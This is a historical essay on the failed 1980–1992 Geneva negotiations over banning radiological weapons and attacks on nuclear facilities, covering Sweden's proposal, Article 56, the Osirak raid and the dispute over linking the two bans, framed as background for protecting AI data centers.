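# The Failed Geneva Talks on Banning Attacks on Nuclear Facilities (1980–1992) and Their Lessons for AI Data Centers

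## What is the Conference on Disarmament, and what was it asked to ban?

Between 1980 and 1992, diplomats in Geneva tried to write a treaty against military attacks on nuclear facilities such as reactors, reprocessing plants, and stores of spent fuel and waste. They met in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in which a limited number of states negotiate arms-control treaties. The subject arose during a separate negotiation on radiological weapons, such as "dirty bombs", which cause harm by spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Sweden asked that the planned treaty on these weapons also cover attacks on nuclear sites, because bombing a reactor could contaminate a region in much the same way. The talks stopped without producing either ban. The question of whether governments can agree to leave one another's strategic sites alone has since returned with proposals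 to protect the data centers that train and run advanced AI models.

### The Conference around 1980

The Conference owes its modern form to the UN General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament. The session was the first time since 1932 that virtually all countries had met to take stock of the subject, according to *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by the US General Accounting Office. The session's Final Document provided for a single negotiating forum, open to the five nuclear-weapon states and 35 others, which first met in January 1979. The forum was called the Committee on Disarmament until 1984, and its papers from those years carry that name.

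The members were divided along Cold War lines. Horibe (2023), in *原子力施設攻撃禁止に関する多国間条約交渉*, a Japanese study of the negotiations, describes a Western group, an Eastern group, a Group of 21 neutral and non-aligned states, and China, which belonged to no group. The Western group had ten members, including the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan. The Eastern group had eight members, the Soviet Union and its allies, though Romania did not sign all of the group's papers. The Group of 21 included India, Brazil, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Sweden. China had a seat from the start but sent no delegation until 1980.

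These groups had no standing in the rules. In February 1980 Iran read out a statement for the Group of 21, which wanted working groups on five subjects, including radiological weapons. The US delegate objected that members negotiated as independent states and that the sponsors should put their names to the paper. According to the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Sixty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1980), the members settled on a footnote listing the 21. The American delegate had a point about the rules, because a bloc could not consent on behalf of the governments in it.

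The Conference made decisions by consensus rather than by vote, so any one of its 40 members could stop a decision. Rule 18 of its rules of procedure, printed in its first annual report (Committee on Disarmament, 1979), requires consensus both for conducting its work and for adopting decisions. After consulting the members, the chairman added that the same rule would apply in every subsidiary body. The rule covered procedure as well as treaty text. In 1979, all members stressed the urgency of a ban on chemical weapons, but they could not agree on how to handle the subject, and in particular on whether to set up a working group.

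Working groups did the drafting. They met informally, while the plenary met in public and mostly heard prepared statements. The Conference adopted a new agenda at the start of each annual session and had to define each group's mandate. On 5 July 1979, for example, it created a group on assurances to states without nuclear weapons, but only "for the duration" of that year's session. The group met seven times in three weeks and recommended that the Conference continue the negotiations in 1980. Members had to agree every year on whether a group should exist and what it should do, so any government could refuse each time.

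Rule 25 required these groups' reports, even those that every member approved, to "reflect faithfully the positions of all the members". A group that could not agree on a clause would therefore write down the competing versions side by side.

In March 1980 the Conference agreed to set up a working group on radiological weapons, one of four groups that year.

### Radiological weapons and the joint proposal of 1979

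The idea of radiological weapons as a separate class goes back to 1948, when a UN commission on conventional armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to set the limits of its own work. The definition covered atomic, radioactive material, lethal chemical and lethal biological weapons, as well as any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons listed. Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, a background paper by a former secretary of the Conference, finds it odd that this definition came from the commission responsible for all other weapons. The definition lasted, and radioactive material weapons stayed on the list for three decades without a treaty covering them.

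Malta brought radiological warfare before the UN General Assembly in 1969, and the Conference's predecessor took it up the next year. The Netherlands then submitted a paper concluding that radiological warfare was possible in theory but had little or no practical significance. The predecessor body agreed and decided only to follow developments.

Radiological weapons came up again after the Soviet Union proposed a general ban on all new types of weapons of mass destruction in 1975. Western governments refused to ban weapons that nobody could yet specify, but offered to negotiate on particular weapons as they were identified. Radiological weapons were specific enough to meet that condition, and they were on the Soviet Union's own list. The United States suggested an agreement on them in 1976, and the two powers opened bilateral talks in 1977. The Final Document of 1978 included both approaches.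 Paragraph 77 called for efforts against new weapons of mass destruction in general, and paragraph 76, a single sentence, called for a convention against the development, production, stockpiling and use of radiological weapons.

Presidents Carter and Brezhnev confirmed at their Vienna summit in June 1979 that their negotiators had agreed on the main elements of such a treaty. The two delegations submitted these elements to the Conference in parallel papers, CD/31 and CD/32, dated 9 July 1979, and explained them the next day. The Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979) contains both paragraph-by-paragraph explanations.

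Paragraph I barred the parties from developing, making, storing or using radiological weapons, and from getting or holding them in any other way. Paragraph II defined these weapons as any device "specifically designed" to spread radioactive material so as to cause destruction, damage or injury through the radiation from its decay, and any radioactive material specifically designed for such use. The definition excluded nuclear explosives and the material they produce. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, gave as examples bombs, shells and demolition charges with a radioactive filling, and equipment that would scatter the material as a liquid or solid particles.

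The words "specifically designed" did not cover spent reactor fuel, since nobody designs it as a weapon. Paragraph III was meant to fill this gap by forbidding the intentional spreading of any other radioactive material, again except what a nuclear explosion produces, to cause destruction, damage or injury. The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, gave the example of taking radioactive material from a reactor's spent fuel rods and spreading it over an area to make it impassable, or over a town to kill people or drive them out.

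Other paragraphs barred parties from helping others break the ban, required them to guard radioactive material against loss or diversion, and preserved their freedom to use it for peaceful purposes. A consultative committee of experts would look into doubts about compliance, and complaints would go to the UN Security Council. Both delegations also read out the same understanding that the treaty would cover only the uses of radioactive material or radiation that it expressly prohibited.

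Non-aligned states criticized the definition. Brazil's delegate argued in April 1981 that defining radiological weapons by excluding nuclear weapons in effect legitimized nuclear weapons, and that a later article disclaiming this effect would only underline it. Brazil and Yugoslavia both wanted a definition that described the weapon by its own characteristics, and Yugoslavia proposed one based on ionizing radiation from natural decay. But the consolidated text that a coordinator of the working group prepared in 1983 repeats the original two-part definition almost word for word.

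No state was known to have a radiological weapon. Hungary's delegate said so on the day he welcomed the joint proposal. According to the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the One Hundred and Twenty-Second Meeting* (1981), Yugoslavia's delegate said that radiological weapons were unknown in any concrete, operative form, and Brazil's delegate feared that other governments would be dismayed if the Conference could offer them only a text on "weapons that do not exist". The United Nations (1985) still wrote in its disarmament yearbook that such weapons "are not known to exist at present".

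The sponsors did not dispute this, but they wanted to ban the weapon before anyone adopted it. Fisher said that in 1948 the world had only a small amount of highly radioactive material, held at a few facilities, but that by 1979 it had piled up at many sites in many countries. Issraelyan added that the spread of nuclear energy might give a very large number of states the technical ability to make a radiological weapon. The first weapon on which the superpowers brought the new Conference an agreed text was one that no army would have to give up.

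### What the law of war already said

A treaty on the conduct of war already protected some nuclear sites. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, regulates wars between states, and its Article 56 protects installations "containing dangerous forces".

- Paragraph 1 names three kinds of installation: dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". It forbids an attack on them, even where they are military objectives, if the attack may release the dangerous forces and so cause severe losses among civilians. The same test covers other military objectives at the site or near it.
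- Paragraph 2 says when the protection ends. Under 2(b) a nuclear power station loses it only if it supplies electricity "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and if attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Under 2(a) a dam or dyke must also have a use other than its normal function. A power station can lose its protection while doing its ordinary job.
- Paragraph 3 preserves the general protection of civilians in every case. It also requires an attacker, even where paragraph 2 applies, to take all practical precautions against a release.
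- Paragraph 4 forbids reprisals against these installations.
- Paragraph 5 tells the parties to a conflict to try not to place military objectives near them, but permits weapons that serve only to defend the site.
- Paragraph 6 urges states to conclude further agreements that give such objects additional protection.
- Paragraph 7 allows the parties to mark a site with three bright orange circles in a row. The marking is optional, and a site without it keeps its protection.

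Whether paragraph 1 of Article 56 forbids an attack depends on the attack's probable consequences, which the attacker has to estimate beforehand. A power reactor that has never received fuel holds nothing dangerous to release, so the article would not protect it, although other rules of war might. The exception in paragraph 2(b) also depends on the attacker's judgment. A commander who can cut the transmission lines has a feasible alternative to bombing the reactor, so on a strict reading the exception should rarely apply. But the commander is the first to decide what is feasible. Sweden later objected to this exception and to the short list of protected facilities, which leaves out reprocessing plants and waste stores. The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not.

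Nuclear sites also came under peacetime rules. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear energy agency in Vienna, uses inspections and accounting to check that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they find and measure on site. Safeguards can therefore provide evidence that a plant is civilian, but they do not oblige other states not to attack it.

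### Where the 1979 text stopped

A power reactor that has been running for some time holds a lot of radioactive material in its fuel. A bomb that broke open both the building and the core could spread some of that material downwind over fields and towns. For the people living there, the effects might be hard to distinguish from those of a radiological weapon, even though the attacker would not have needed to build, store or transport anything radioactive.

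The joint proposal did not clearly cover such an attack. Paragraph II defined the banned weapons as devices "specifically designed" to scatter radioactive material, and neither a reactor nor an ordinary bomb fits that definition. Paragraph III came closer. It covered radioactive material that was not designed as a weapon and did not come from a nuclear explosion, which includes the contents of a reactor core. But it applied only where someone spread the material in order to do harm by radiation. An air force that destroyed a reactor to black out a city, or to stop a neighbor's suspected weapons program, could say that the contamination was a side effect. The understanding that both sponsors had read out made a broader reading even harder, because it limited the treaty to the uses it expressly prohibited. Article 56 applied to some of these cases, but only where the target was a power station,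 and subject to its exception.

Sweden's delegate, Curt Lidgard, raised the point on 26 February 1980, before the working group existed. He told the Conference that attacks on reactors and other fuel-cycle facilities might carry a "considerably larger risk of damage and injury" than directly spreading radioactive substances, which the draft would ban. He suggested that a treaty against radiological warfare should cover every facility with large amounts of radioactive material and allow no operational exceptions.

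## Why did Sweden want attacks on nuclear facilities included?

On 30 June 1980, four months after Lidgard's speech, Sweden submitted its own wording for the first three articles of the treaty. The superpowers had proposed a ban on radiological weapons, but the Swedish paper was for a treaty "prohibiting radiological warfare", including the development, production, stockpiling and use of the weapons, according to the Conference's 1980 report to the United Nations. A Swedish memorandum of 13 March 1981 explained Sweden's reasons further.

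### The Swedish argument

Sweden was concerned with the harm, regardless of the device or method that caused it. According to the Federal Republic of Germany's *Issues Relating to a Prohibition of Attacks Against Nuclear Facilities* (1982), which opens with a summary of both Swedish documents, Sweden saw a real danger that military attacks on installations holding large amounts of radioactive substances would spread them during a war and cause mass destruction.

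The superpowers wanted to ban radiological weapons before anyone had them. Because no such weapons existed, Sweden was more concerned about attacks on reactors and spent-fuel stores, whose radioactive contents an enemy could release with bombs it already had. It therefore asked that Article III mention "the main source of radiological warfare, i.e. attacks on nuclear installations".

The wording of such a clause would matter because the existing Article III left an attacker free to call the contamination a side effect. In July 1981, Inga Thorsson, Sweden's under-secretary of state for disarmament, described the Swedish proposal as a ban on attacks "releasing the radioactivity" in an installation, to the detriment of people and the environment. Under that description, the ban depended on an attack's results, not the attacker's purpose. On the same day Belgium's delegate, Onkelinx, whose government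 broadly agreed with Sweden's, described it as a ban on deliberate attacks made in order to cause a release, which would have let an attacker again claim that the contamination was a side effect. Both speeches are in the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the One Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1981).

Some delegations objected in 1980 that Article 56 already prohibited these attacks. Sweden answered that the article covered no nuclear installations except power stations, was meant only to protect civilians nearby, and let military considerations override humanitarian ones. It wanted a treaty that would "cover all important risks" and leave no loopholes.

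Even West Germany, which disagreed with Sweden on much else, accepted that a release from another kind of nuclear installation would be as hazardous as one from a power station. It also cited the article's call for further agreements.

Sweden probably wanted the ban in a disarmament treaty because it objected to the military exceptions in Article 56. The 1979 text banned the use of radiological weapons with no exception for military need. If bombing a reactor counted as radiological warfare, the same ban would apply, and a commander could not invoke the Article 56 exceptions to justify the attack.

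Supporters of the 1979 text resisted this reclassification. They argued in 1980 that the concept of radiological warfare would confuse the law of armed conflict, and that their text already covered such warfare if it meant military action with radiological weapons. They also did not want to add more problems to a preventive treaty. The argument about confusion has some merit, since two treaties with different exceptions would have covered the same air raid. But Sweden wanted that overlap, because the stricter rule would then apply to the states that accepted it.

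### Belgium, the Group of 21 and the empty treaty

Horibe names Sweden and Belgium as the states that raised the question of attacks on reactors and other fuel-cycle facilities. Belgium's support was limited. Its delegate, Onkelinx, recalled that Belgium had asked in 1980 whether the subject belonged in this treaty or elsewhere, and he did not want to settle that yet. He thought adding it would substantially alter the treaty's scope and raise legal and verification problems. As a compromise, he proposed stating the principle in the treaty and negotiating the details later.

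Belgium also wanted to finish the radiological weapons treaty before the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament in 1982, partly to show that the Conference could produce results. Onkelinx said that the mere existence of an agreement would have symbolic value in the circumstances. Sweden, however, thought the treaty could damage the Conference's reputation. Thorsson called the original draft "completely lacking in substance" and doubted that going forward with it was useful.

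Horibe reports that other members of the Group of 21 took up this complaint. They argued that the treaty should ban the hostile use of radioactive material and not be an empty measure against a weapon that no state had or was even thinking of developing. Supporters of the 1979 text replied that this would narrow the treaty, because their version also banned development, production and stockpiling. Sweden's own title addressed that objection by covering these activities as well as hostile use.

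Part of the irritation concerned nuclear disarmament more than reactors. The United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, and Japan and Group of 21 states thought banning radiological weapons far less urgent than disarming those. Thorsson complained that the superpowers had refused for years to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests in the Conference but had readily brought it this treaty. She said Sweden had joined the talks to accommodate them and had received no concession in return, such as a working group on nuclear tests. Because Sweden held this view of the original treaty, it risked little by insisting on a broader one. The superpowers wanted the treaty and had more to lose from a delay.

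### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building with French help. Horibe notes that it was the first reactor destroyed by an armed attack. Iran had tried to hit it in September 1980, at the start of its war with Iraq, but had not damaged it. Iran did not admit the attack, and Iraq, worried about its army's morale, denied that the target had been a nuclear facility. The raid therefore caused no serious international dispute and did little to help Sweden's proposal, which was then three months old.

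Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor caused a very large dispute. Iraq had placed the reactor under safeguards and said its purpose was peaceful. Israel maintained that Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear weapons and that the raid was self-defense. Israel struck before Iraq had loaded fuel into the reactor, so the bombing released no radiation from its core.

Other governments condemned the attack harshly. Jordan's delegate told the IAEA General Conference that it was part of a policy of aggression against the whole Arab nation, and brought up Israel's own reactor at Dimona. In Geneva, Thorsson said the attack showed "a horrifying distrust" of international efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The plant was under safeguards, and Israel had bombed it because it did not trust them to keep the plant peaceful.

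Thorsson argued that Israel's raid on Osirak should convince any rational mind to listen to Sweden's proposal. Onkelinx, more cautiously, said that the raid had made the question much more relevant but was not what the proposal was about, and could only have foreshadowed what Sweden wanted to prohibit. Onkelinx's reading seems better. The raid showed that a government would bomb a reactor despite safeguards and expected condemnation, but not that anyone would do so to spread radiation, which Israel had timed the attack to avoid.

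The raid still strengthened the campaign for a ban. States in the Group of 21 pressed hard for one within the radiological weapons treaty. Japan, which had 26 nuclear power plants and a reprocessing plant, began to treat the matter as a serious national interest. Prime Minister Zenko Suzuki raised the security of peaceful nuclear facilities at the special session in June 1982, and the foreign ministry commissioned a study of the effects of an attack on a reactor. In March 1982 the working group agreed to hold separate meetings on attacks, although one delegation stayed away and others doubted that the Conference had the authority to negotiate on the subject.

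The purpose of the ban also began to change. In the special report that the Committee on Disarmament (1982) sent to the General Assembly, some delegations argued that the ban should not only prevent mass destruction but also restore confidence in peaceful nuclear programs, which they thought the Israeli attack had badly damaged. On this view, a small research reactor deserved protection as much as a large power station, and leaving it out would discriminate against developing countries. Sweden had based its case on the amount of radioactive material an attack could release. The new argument did not depend on a release, and it brought Sweden allies who wanted a different treaty.

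The contamination argument was awkward because it also applied to military reactors, whose fallout is no less dangerous than that from civilian ones. In a 1982 working paper, one delegation conceded that there might be good arguments for protecting civilian, military and dual-purpose facilities alike, but concluded that political difficulties seemed to rule out protecting the military ones. Delegations that wanted a comprehensive ban quoted the concession, and the delegation that wrote the paper responded by quoting its conclusion.

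### What the West German experts expected a bomb to do

In the spring of 1982 two West German experts spoke to the working group about the technical side of the problem. The paper West Germany submitted on 13 September roughly summarizes their remarks. They considered only civilian installations with a lot of radioactive material: power and research reactors, including those that had shut down; stores of spent fuel; reprocessing plants; plants making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel; and the containers used to move material between these sites.

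Engineers designed nuclear plants to withstand earthquakes, aircraft crashes and chemical explosions, not war, but the same features gave some protection against weapons. The most important of these features in a reactor was the containment, the strong outer structure meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident. But standards varied greatly between countries, and older plants were often weaker than newer ones in the same country.

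- **A conventional bomb, for instance one with 1,000 kg of TNT.** They assumed that some existing plants would release part of their radioactive material.
- **A nuclear explosion a short distance from a reactor.** Only the blast would matter to the containment. It might damage the structure, and under certain circumstances the core could melt, with effects some hours later.
- **A sufficiently powerful nuclear weapon that hit the containment or exploded right beside it.** This would probably destroy the containment at once and, in particularly unfavorable conditions, vaporize part of the core. Even then the weapon's own fallout would predominate for the first few weeks.
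- **A nuclear weapon used against another type of plant with similar containment.** These plants would mostly be safer than a reactor, because they would settle into a safe state without power or cooling water. After a direct hit, though, the material from the plant might eventually do more harm than the fallout from the weapon.

The conventional bomb case matters most for Sweden's argument because many air forces had bombs of that size. The experts agreed with Sweden on the physics. They confirmed that contamination did not require a nuclear weapon or any special device, and they thought a release could make large areas unusable for many decades.

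The experts gave their support without estimating how many plants were vulnerable, how much material would escape or how many people would die. They listed the factors that would decide the outcome, such as the weapon, the distance, the design of the plant, the weather and how quickly people on the ground could respond. A direct hit on a modern power station might release little radioactive material, while a hit on an old plant with weak containment might be a catastrophe. Delegates could learn from the experts that attacks were dangerous, but could not judge how dangerous an attack on a particular plant would be.

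### Why they expected accidents

The experts could see why an army might want to destroy a reactor. A limited attack could do great damage, and the loss of electricity would hurt industry and defense. They thought that the reasons against it were stronger:

- Contamination could interfere with the attacker's own operations in ways that nobody could calculate in advance.
- Destroying a reactor in a conventional war would amount to starting an "indirect nuclear war", and the other side's reaction would be unpredictable.
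- An attacker could cut the enemy's electricity more safely by bombing conventional power stations and transformers.
- A state with nuclear weapons had no need of the extra radiation.
- An invader would probably want to capture such a valuable plant intact.
- Armies were moving toward precision weapons with limited and predictable effects.

They concluded that a stray bomb or shell was more likely to destroy a nuclear plant than a deliberate attack was. The danger would depend on where the fighting took place, and military targets near the plant would increase it.

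If the experts were right, reactors were poor weapons, which undercuts Thorsson's claim that attacks on nuclear installations were the only credible way of waging radiological warfare apart from nuclear explosions. But their reasoning does not support the 1979 text either. A purpose-built radiological weapon would also contaminate ground that the attacker might need to cross and risk an unpredictable response, and the attacker would have to build it first. The experts gave governments reason to doubt that anyone would wage radiological warfare by either method. Sweden could still argue that attacks on reactors deserved more attention, because reactors already existed and a war could damage them even if nobody wanted to spread radiation.

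The list is persuasive for a land war in Central Europe, where an advancing army would have to live with the fallout, but it does not fit Israel's attack on Osirak. The experts did not take that attack into account, although it had happened the year before they spoke. Israel was not trying to cut Iraq's electricity or capture the reactor, and by striking before the reactor was fueled it avoided the contamination that was supposed to deter an attacker. A government that wants to stop a suspected weapons program has a motive for a deliberate attack that the experts did not consider, and bombing a transformer would not achieve its aim.

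If accidents were the main danger, a ban on deliberate attacks would do little about it, since it wouldn't stop a pilot from aiming at a bridge and hitting a reactor. The remedy for such accidents is to keep nuclear plants away from potential military targets, and some countries already required a minimum distance between them. They calculated the distance when they licensed a plant, based on the weapons an enemy would probably use against the target, how far those weapons might miss and how strong the plant was. The country's own armed forces were then responsible for keeping the area clear.

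### The trouble with protective zones

West Germany considered turning this practice into an international rule. It said that only protective zones could fully protect nuclear installations. States would exchange lists of their sites and mark the sites so that pilots and ground troops could recognize them. Each site could have an inner circle free of all military targets and an outer circle free of certain types, such as hardened targets, which an enemy would presumably attack with heavier weapons. Armies fighting nearby would have to take the site into account.

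Because plants differed in strength, the zones would either vary in size or all have to be fairly large to suit the weakest plants. In a country with many nuclear installations, the zones might also cover a substantial part of the territory. West Germany feared that this would create "sanctuaries" and doubted that states could establish such zones in the near future.

The strength of the second objection depends on the radius of the zones, which the Federal Republic of Germany did not give. If a country had twenty sites whose zones did not overlap, a radius of 10 km would cover about 6,300 square kilometers, or 2.5% of an area the size of West Germany. A radius of 30 km would cover about 56,500 square kilometers, or more than a fifth. The smaller area might have been tolerable, but the larger one would have been very hard to accept for a country that expected to be a battlefield, and the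 need to allow for the weakest plants pushed the radius upward.

As an alternative, West Germany suggested a general ban on attacks that would build on Article 56 and extend it beyond power stations. States could also exchange lists and limit military activity near the sites. West Germany admitted that a general ban would protect less than zones would. Without the lists and limits, the ban would do least about the accidents that West Germany's own experts thought most likely. The government still considered better protection desirable, but in an agreement separate from the treaty on radiological weapons.

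## Should one treaty cover both radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear facilities?

West Germany's wish for a separate agreement put it on one side of a dispute over what delegates called linkage, or whether the two bans had to be negotiated and concluded together. The United States, the Soviet Union and their allies wanted a treaty on radiological weapons soon. The states that wanted a ban on attacks had reason to fear that nobody would negotiate one afterward, so they wanted both bans in one treaty, or at least negotiated at the same time. The dispute lasted from 1982 to 1987 and was as much about how to organize the talks as about what a treaty should say.

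### Wegener's questionnaire

Henning Wegener, West Germany's representative, chaired the working group on radiological weapons in 1982. The group met 12 times that spring but did not finish a treaty in time for the General Assembly's special session on disarmament, which took no action on the subject. Wegener sent the delegations a questionnaire, mainly about how the ban on weapons and the ban on attacks related to each other. According to the Committee on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on Radiological Weapons* (1982), the relationship between the two bans had earlier threatened to deadlock the negotiations.

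Wegener summarized the replies on 2 September, stressing that this was his personal reading and was meant to bring out any common ground. Some governments had become more flexible about how to organize the work, but the difficulty remained, and several delegations used the meeting to restate their views on other clauses.

The members agreed to keep negotiating. Some delegations wanted to negotiate on radiological weapons and on attacks simultaneously, while others reserved their position. Simultaneous talks suited the Group of 21, whose members had pressed hardest for a ban on attacks since the bombing of Osirak. This was a smaller demand than a single treaty, because two groups could work in parallel on two texts, but it would have stopped the weapons treaty from getting ahead. Horibe thinks the disagreement could have made the negotiations impossible, and that the members barely preserved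 a consensus for continuing.

### What governments proposed in 1982

Japan submitted the first detailed compromise on 1 September. It argued that both bans had the same aim, to limit the harm from scattered radioactive material, but that a single treaty would have trouble dealing with both because one concerned a weapon and the other an act. Japan proposed putting the ban on attacks in an optional protocol to the weapons treaty, which would bind only the parties that chose to accept it. It recognized that joining the protocol might have complicated consequences for a state's security. Two days later, Japan corrected one paragraph of its *Prohibition of Attacks Against Nuclear Facilities* (1982) to make clear that it had "no intention to exclude" an independent treaty.

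An optional protocol would have let governments that wanted only the weapons treaty join that treaty without the protocol, and given the others a text on attacks from the same negotiation. But the governments least willing to give up attacks, whose promises mattered most, could have stayed out of the protocol. Japan also needed the Conference to agree to negotiate on attacks, and Horibe notes that some members opposed this.

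West Germany preferred two agreements. It expected clauses on attacks to go far beyond the treaty governments had first had in mind and to take considerably more time. Because so many countries had asked for better protection, it suggested an article in the weapons treaty that would oblige the parties to start negotiations on attacks as soon as possible, but not to finish them. States in the Group of 21 had little reason to trust such a promise after years of waiting for talks on a nuclear test ban.

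Zaleski reports that Sweden suggested one treaty with two protocols, one on radiological weapons and the other on attacks on nuclear facilities. Sweden's plan gave the two bans equal rank, while Japan's made the ban on attacks a supplement to the ban on weapons. How closely Sweden's plan linked the bans would have depended on whether a state could accept one protocol and refuse the other.

The United States and Britain opposed combining the two bans in one treaty. The United States still held that the Conference should keep discussing attacks, whatever the final American view turned out to be. Britain considered a single treaty neither practical nor desirable, and the Soviet Union and its allies took much the same view until 1985.

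Despite these differences, Japan, Sweden, West Germany and Hungary, a Soviet ally, jointly sponsored a General Assembly resolution in 1982, which passed without a vote. It asked the Conference to continue negotiating the weapons treaty and aim to conclude it soon, but on attacks it asked the Conference only to "continue its search for a solution". This difference in wording let each sponsor keep its own view on whether to link the two issues. The same four countries sponsored another text on radiological weapons in November 1983, the *Revised draft resolution* (1983).

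### A weapon and an act

The main substantive objection to a single treaty was that it would combine a ban on a type of weapon with a ban on a type of attack. The Federal Republic of Germany argued this most fully. A treaty on radiological weapons would stop states from using radioactive substances as weapons, but a reactor is not built as a weapon and has the effect of one only when another country destroys it. That effect would come from what West Germany called a "multiplicator effect", in which a bomb sets off a release far more harmful than its own explosion. West Germany compared this to breaching a dam with ordinary bombs and letting the flood do the damage. It saw nothing in common between the two subjects except the military use of ionizing radiation. It also found it hard to say what a ban on "radiological warfare" would cover beyond attacks on installations.

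A weapons ban applies in peacetime, and a state breaks it by making or keeping a banned weapon. A state breaks a ban on attacks by striking a protected site, so the drafters have to define protected places instead of forbidden devices. A state that accepts a weapons ban gives something up, whereas a state with a protected reactor gains protection and may have to show that the reactor qualifies.

But the joint proposal of 1979 already mixed the two kinds of rule. Using a weapon is an act, and so is scattering spent fuel over a town, which the proposal's third paragraph forbade. If a disarmament treaty could forbid that, it could also forbid bombing the building where the fuel was stored. The sponsors could still object that an attacker might not intend the contamination, but a drafter can deal with intent without writing a second treaty.

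The comparison with a dam does not help West Germany much either. Its own experts had spoken of an "indirect nuclear war", a term that does not fit a flood, and the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction did not include water. The comparison is more useful as a point about existing law, since Article 56 protects dams and nuclear power stations in the same paragraph.

Japan accepted the distinction between a weapon and an act, but concluded only that the rules should be in two documents, one attached to the other. The distinction seems to justify little more than that. It is a good reason to write different clauses on definitions and verification, but it does not show that governments had to agree on them at different times.

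### Whether the subject belonged to the laws of war

Some allies of the superpowers also objected that any protection beyond the First Additional Protocol belonged, like the Protocol itself, in the laws of war and not in the Conference on Disarmament. In 1983 some delegations still said that existing law gave substantial protection and that they were not convinced more was needed.

The other side repeated Sweden's complaints about Article 56, and Japan too pointed out that it covered only power stations. Some delegations added that the article left tactical commanders to interpret it. Delegates also asked whether the ENMOD Convention, a 1970s treaty against the hostile use of environmental modification, applied to attacks on civilian nuclear facilities.

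The claim that existing law was enough is the weaker of the two. West Germany said that the general law of war might protect the plants that Article 56 left out. That law requires attackers to aim primarily at military targets, limits their choice of methods, and always requires proportionality. But these principles leave the attacker to weigh military gain against civilian harm in each case, and Sweden wanted a rule that removed that weighing.

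The claim that another forum should do the work was more reasonable, since Article 56 itself called for further agreements, though it did not say where states should negotiate them. The Conference had the advantage that all five nuclear-weapon states belonged to it. The United States had not joined the Protocol, so an amendment to it would not have bound the Americans. According to Horibe, the United States did not oppose working within the Protocol's framework. But it had not decided that attacks on nuclear facilities needed any new legal measure, and was still saying so in 1989, so a change of forum would not have settled the question.

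Another long-standing objection was that overlapping treaties would confuse the law. In 1983 an American delegate, Morris Busby, drafted a weapons treaty with a clause stating that nothing in it would limit or detract from existing rules on armed conflict. With such a clause, a ban on attacks could have coexisted with Article 56. Officers might even have found the ban easier to follow, since never attacking a listed site requires less judgment than applying the exception in Article 56.

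This objection weakened somewhat over the summer of 1983. In August, the working group on radiological weapons recorded that both subjects needed a solution and that the Conference "could continue to be the most appropriate forum". Any member could have blocked that sentence under the consensus rule, but none did.

### The split of 1983

The chairman in 1983 was Curt Lidgard, the Swedish delegate who had first raised the subject in 1980. He got the work moving by postponing the dispute over linkage. On 8 April the working group split into Group A, for radiological weapons in the "traditional" sense, and Group B, for attacks on nuclear facilities. Both groups were to set linkage aside until the full working group returned to it late in the session. One government said it would not block the arrangement but would not take part in Group B.

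Busby coordinated Group A, and two Soviet diplomats, Yury Nazarkin and then Boris Prokofiev, coordinated Group B. Both groups therefore had a coordinator whose government opposed a single treaty. Sweden gained a separate group that met regularly to discuss attacks on nuclear facilities.

Group A worked on the unsettled questions: the definition of a radiological weapon, the clause on peaceful uses, the parties' obligations on nuclear disarmament, and compliance. On 3 August, Busby compiled a complete draft treaty with the disputed words in brackets. The group still had not agreed on the text after 12 meetings, and passed it on as Busby's responsibility alone. Opponents of linkage had complained since 1981 that Sweden's proposal would prolong the negotiations, but Group A could not finish the weapons treaty even without having to discuss attacks.

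The full working group took up linkage on 11 and 15 August, about two weeks before the session closed. The secretariat had collected the proposals, and delegations added two more. The table lists all eight, taken from the Committee on Disarmament's report for 1983. The right-hand column shows what each would have meant for a government that wanted only the weapons ban.

| Form of agreement | Could a government have had the weapons ban alone? |
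|---|---|
| One treaty on both subjects, because an attack on a nuclear facility would amount to using a radiological weapon | No |
| One general treaty with a protocol on each subject | Only if it could choose between the protocols |
| A weapons treaty with a protocol on attacks, either integral or optional | Yes if the protocol was optional, no if it was integral |
| Two treaties, with an understanding that the conclusion of one would wait for the other | Not until both were ready |
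| A weapons treaty with an understanding that states should amend existing law, particularly the First Additional Protocol, to cover attacks fully | Yes |
| Two treaties with no link | Yes |
| A weapons treaty that obliged its parties to start negotiations on attacks as soon as possible | Yes, but it would have had to start talks |
| A weapons treaty with an understanding that states would consider attacks further, with a view to agreement | Yes, with a looser commitment to talk |

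The members remained far apart on whether a state should be able to accept the ban on radiological weapons without also accepting the ban on attacking nuclear facilities. International lawyers had supplied legal devices for linking the two bans to almost any degree, but drafting could not settle the disagreement.

The case for a single treaty rested on the idea that attacking a reactor was equivalent to using a radiological weapon. In Group B, some delegations doubted that this idea, or the idea of mass destruction, would be productive. They wanted to settle the main purpose of a new ban, work out its practical limits and then see how much existing law already covered. Others answered that preventing mass destruction by radiological warfare was the basis of the group's work. A ban on attacks belonged in the treaty against radiological weapons if an attack was a form of radiological warfare,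 but Article 56 was the natural place to start if the purpose was to strengthen the legal protection of certain buildings.

The equivalence also did not suit the delegations that had wanted to protect even small research reactors since the attack on Osirak. This gave opponents of linkage another reason to treat attacks on nuclear facilities separately.

### Sweden's single text of 1984

In 1984 the members could not agree to work in two groups again. The Conference set up a committee on radiological weapons on 17 April, but delegations still disagreed about how to settle whether one treaty should cover both subjects, and the committee worked as one body. They had accepted separate groups in 1983 because they expected to settle the question that August. They did not, so a government that wanted a single treaty might have worried that another year of separate work would make two treaties the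 default.

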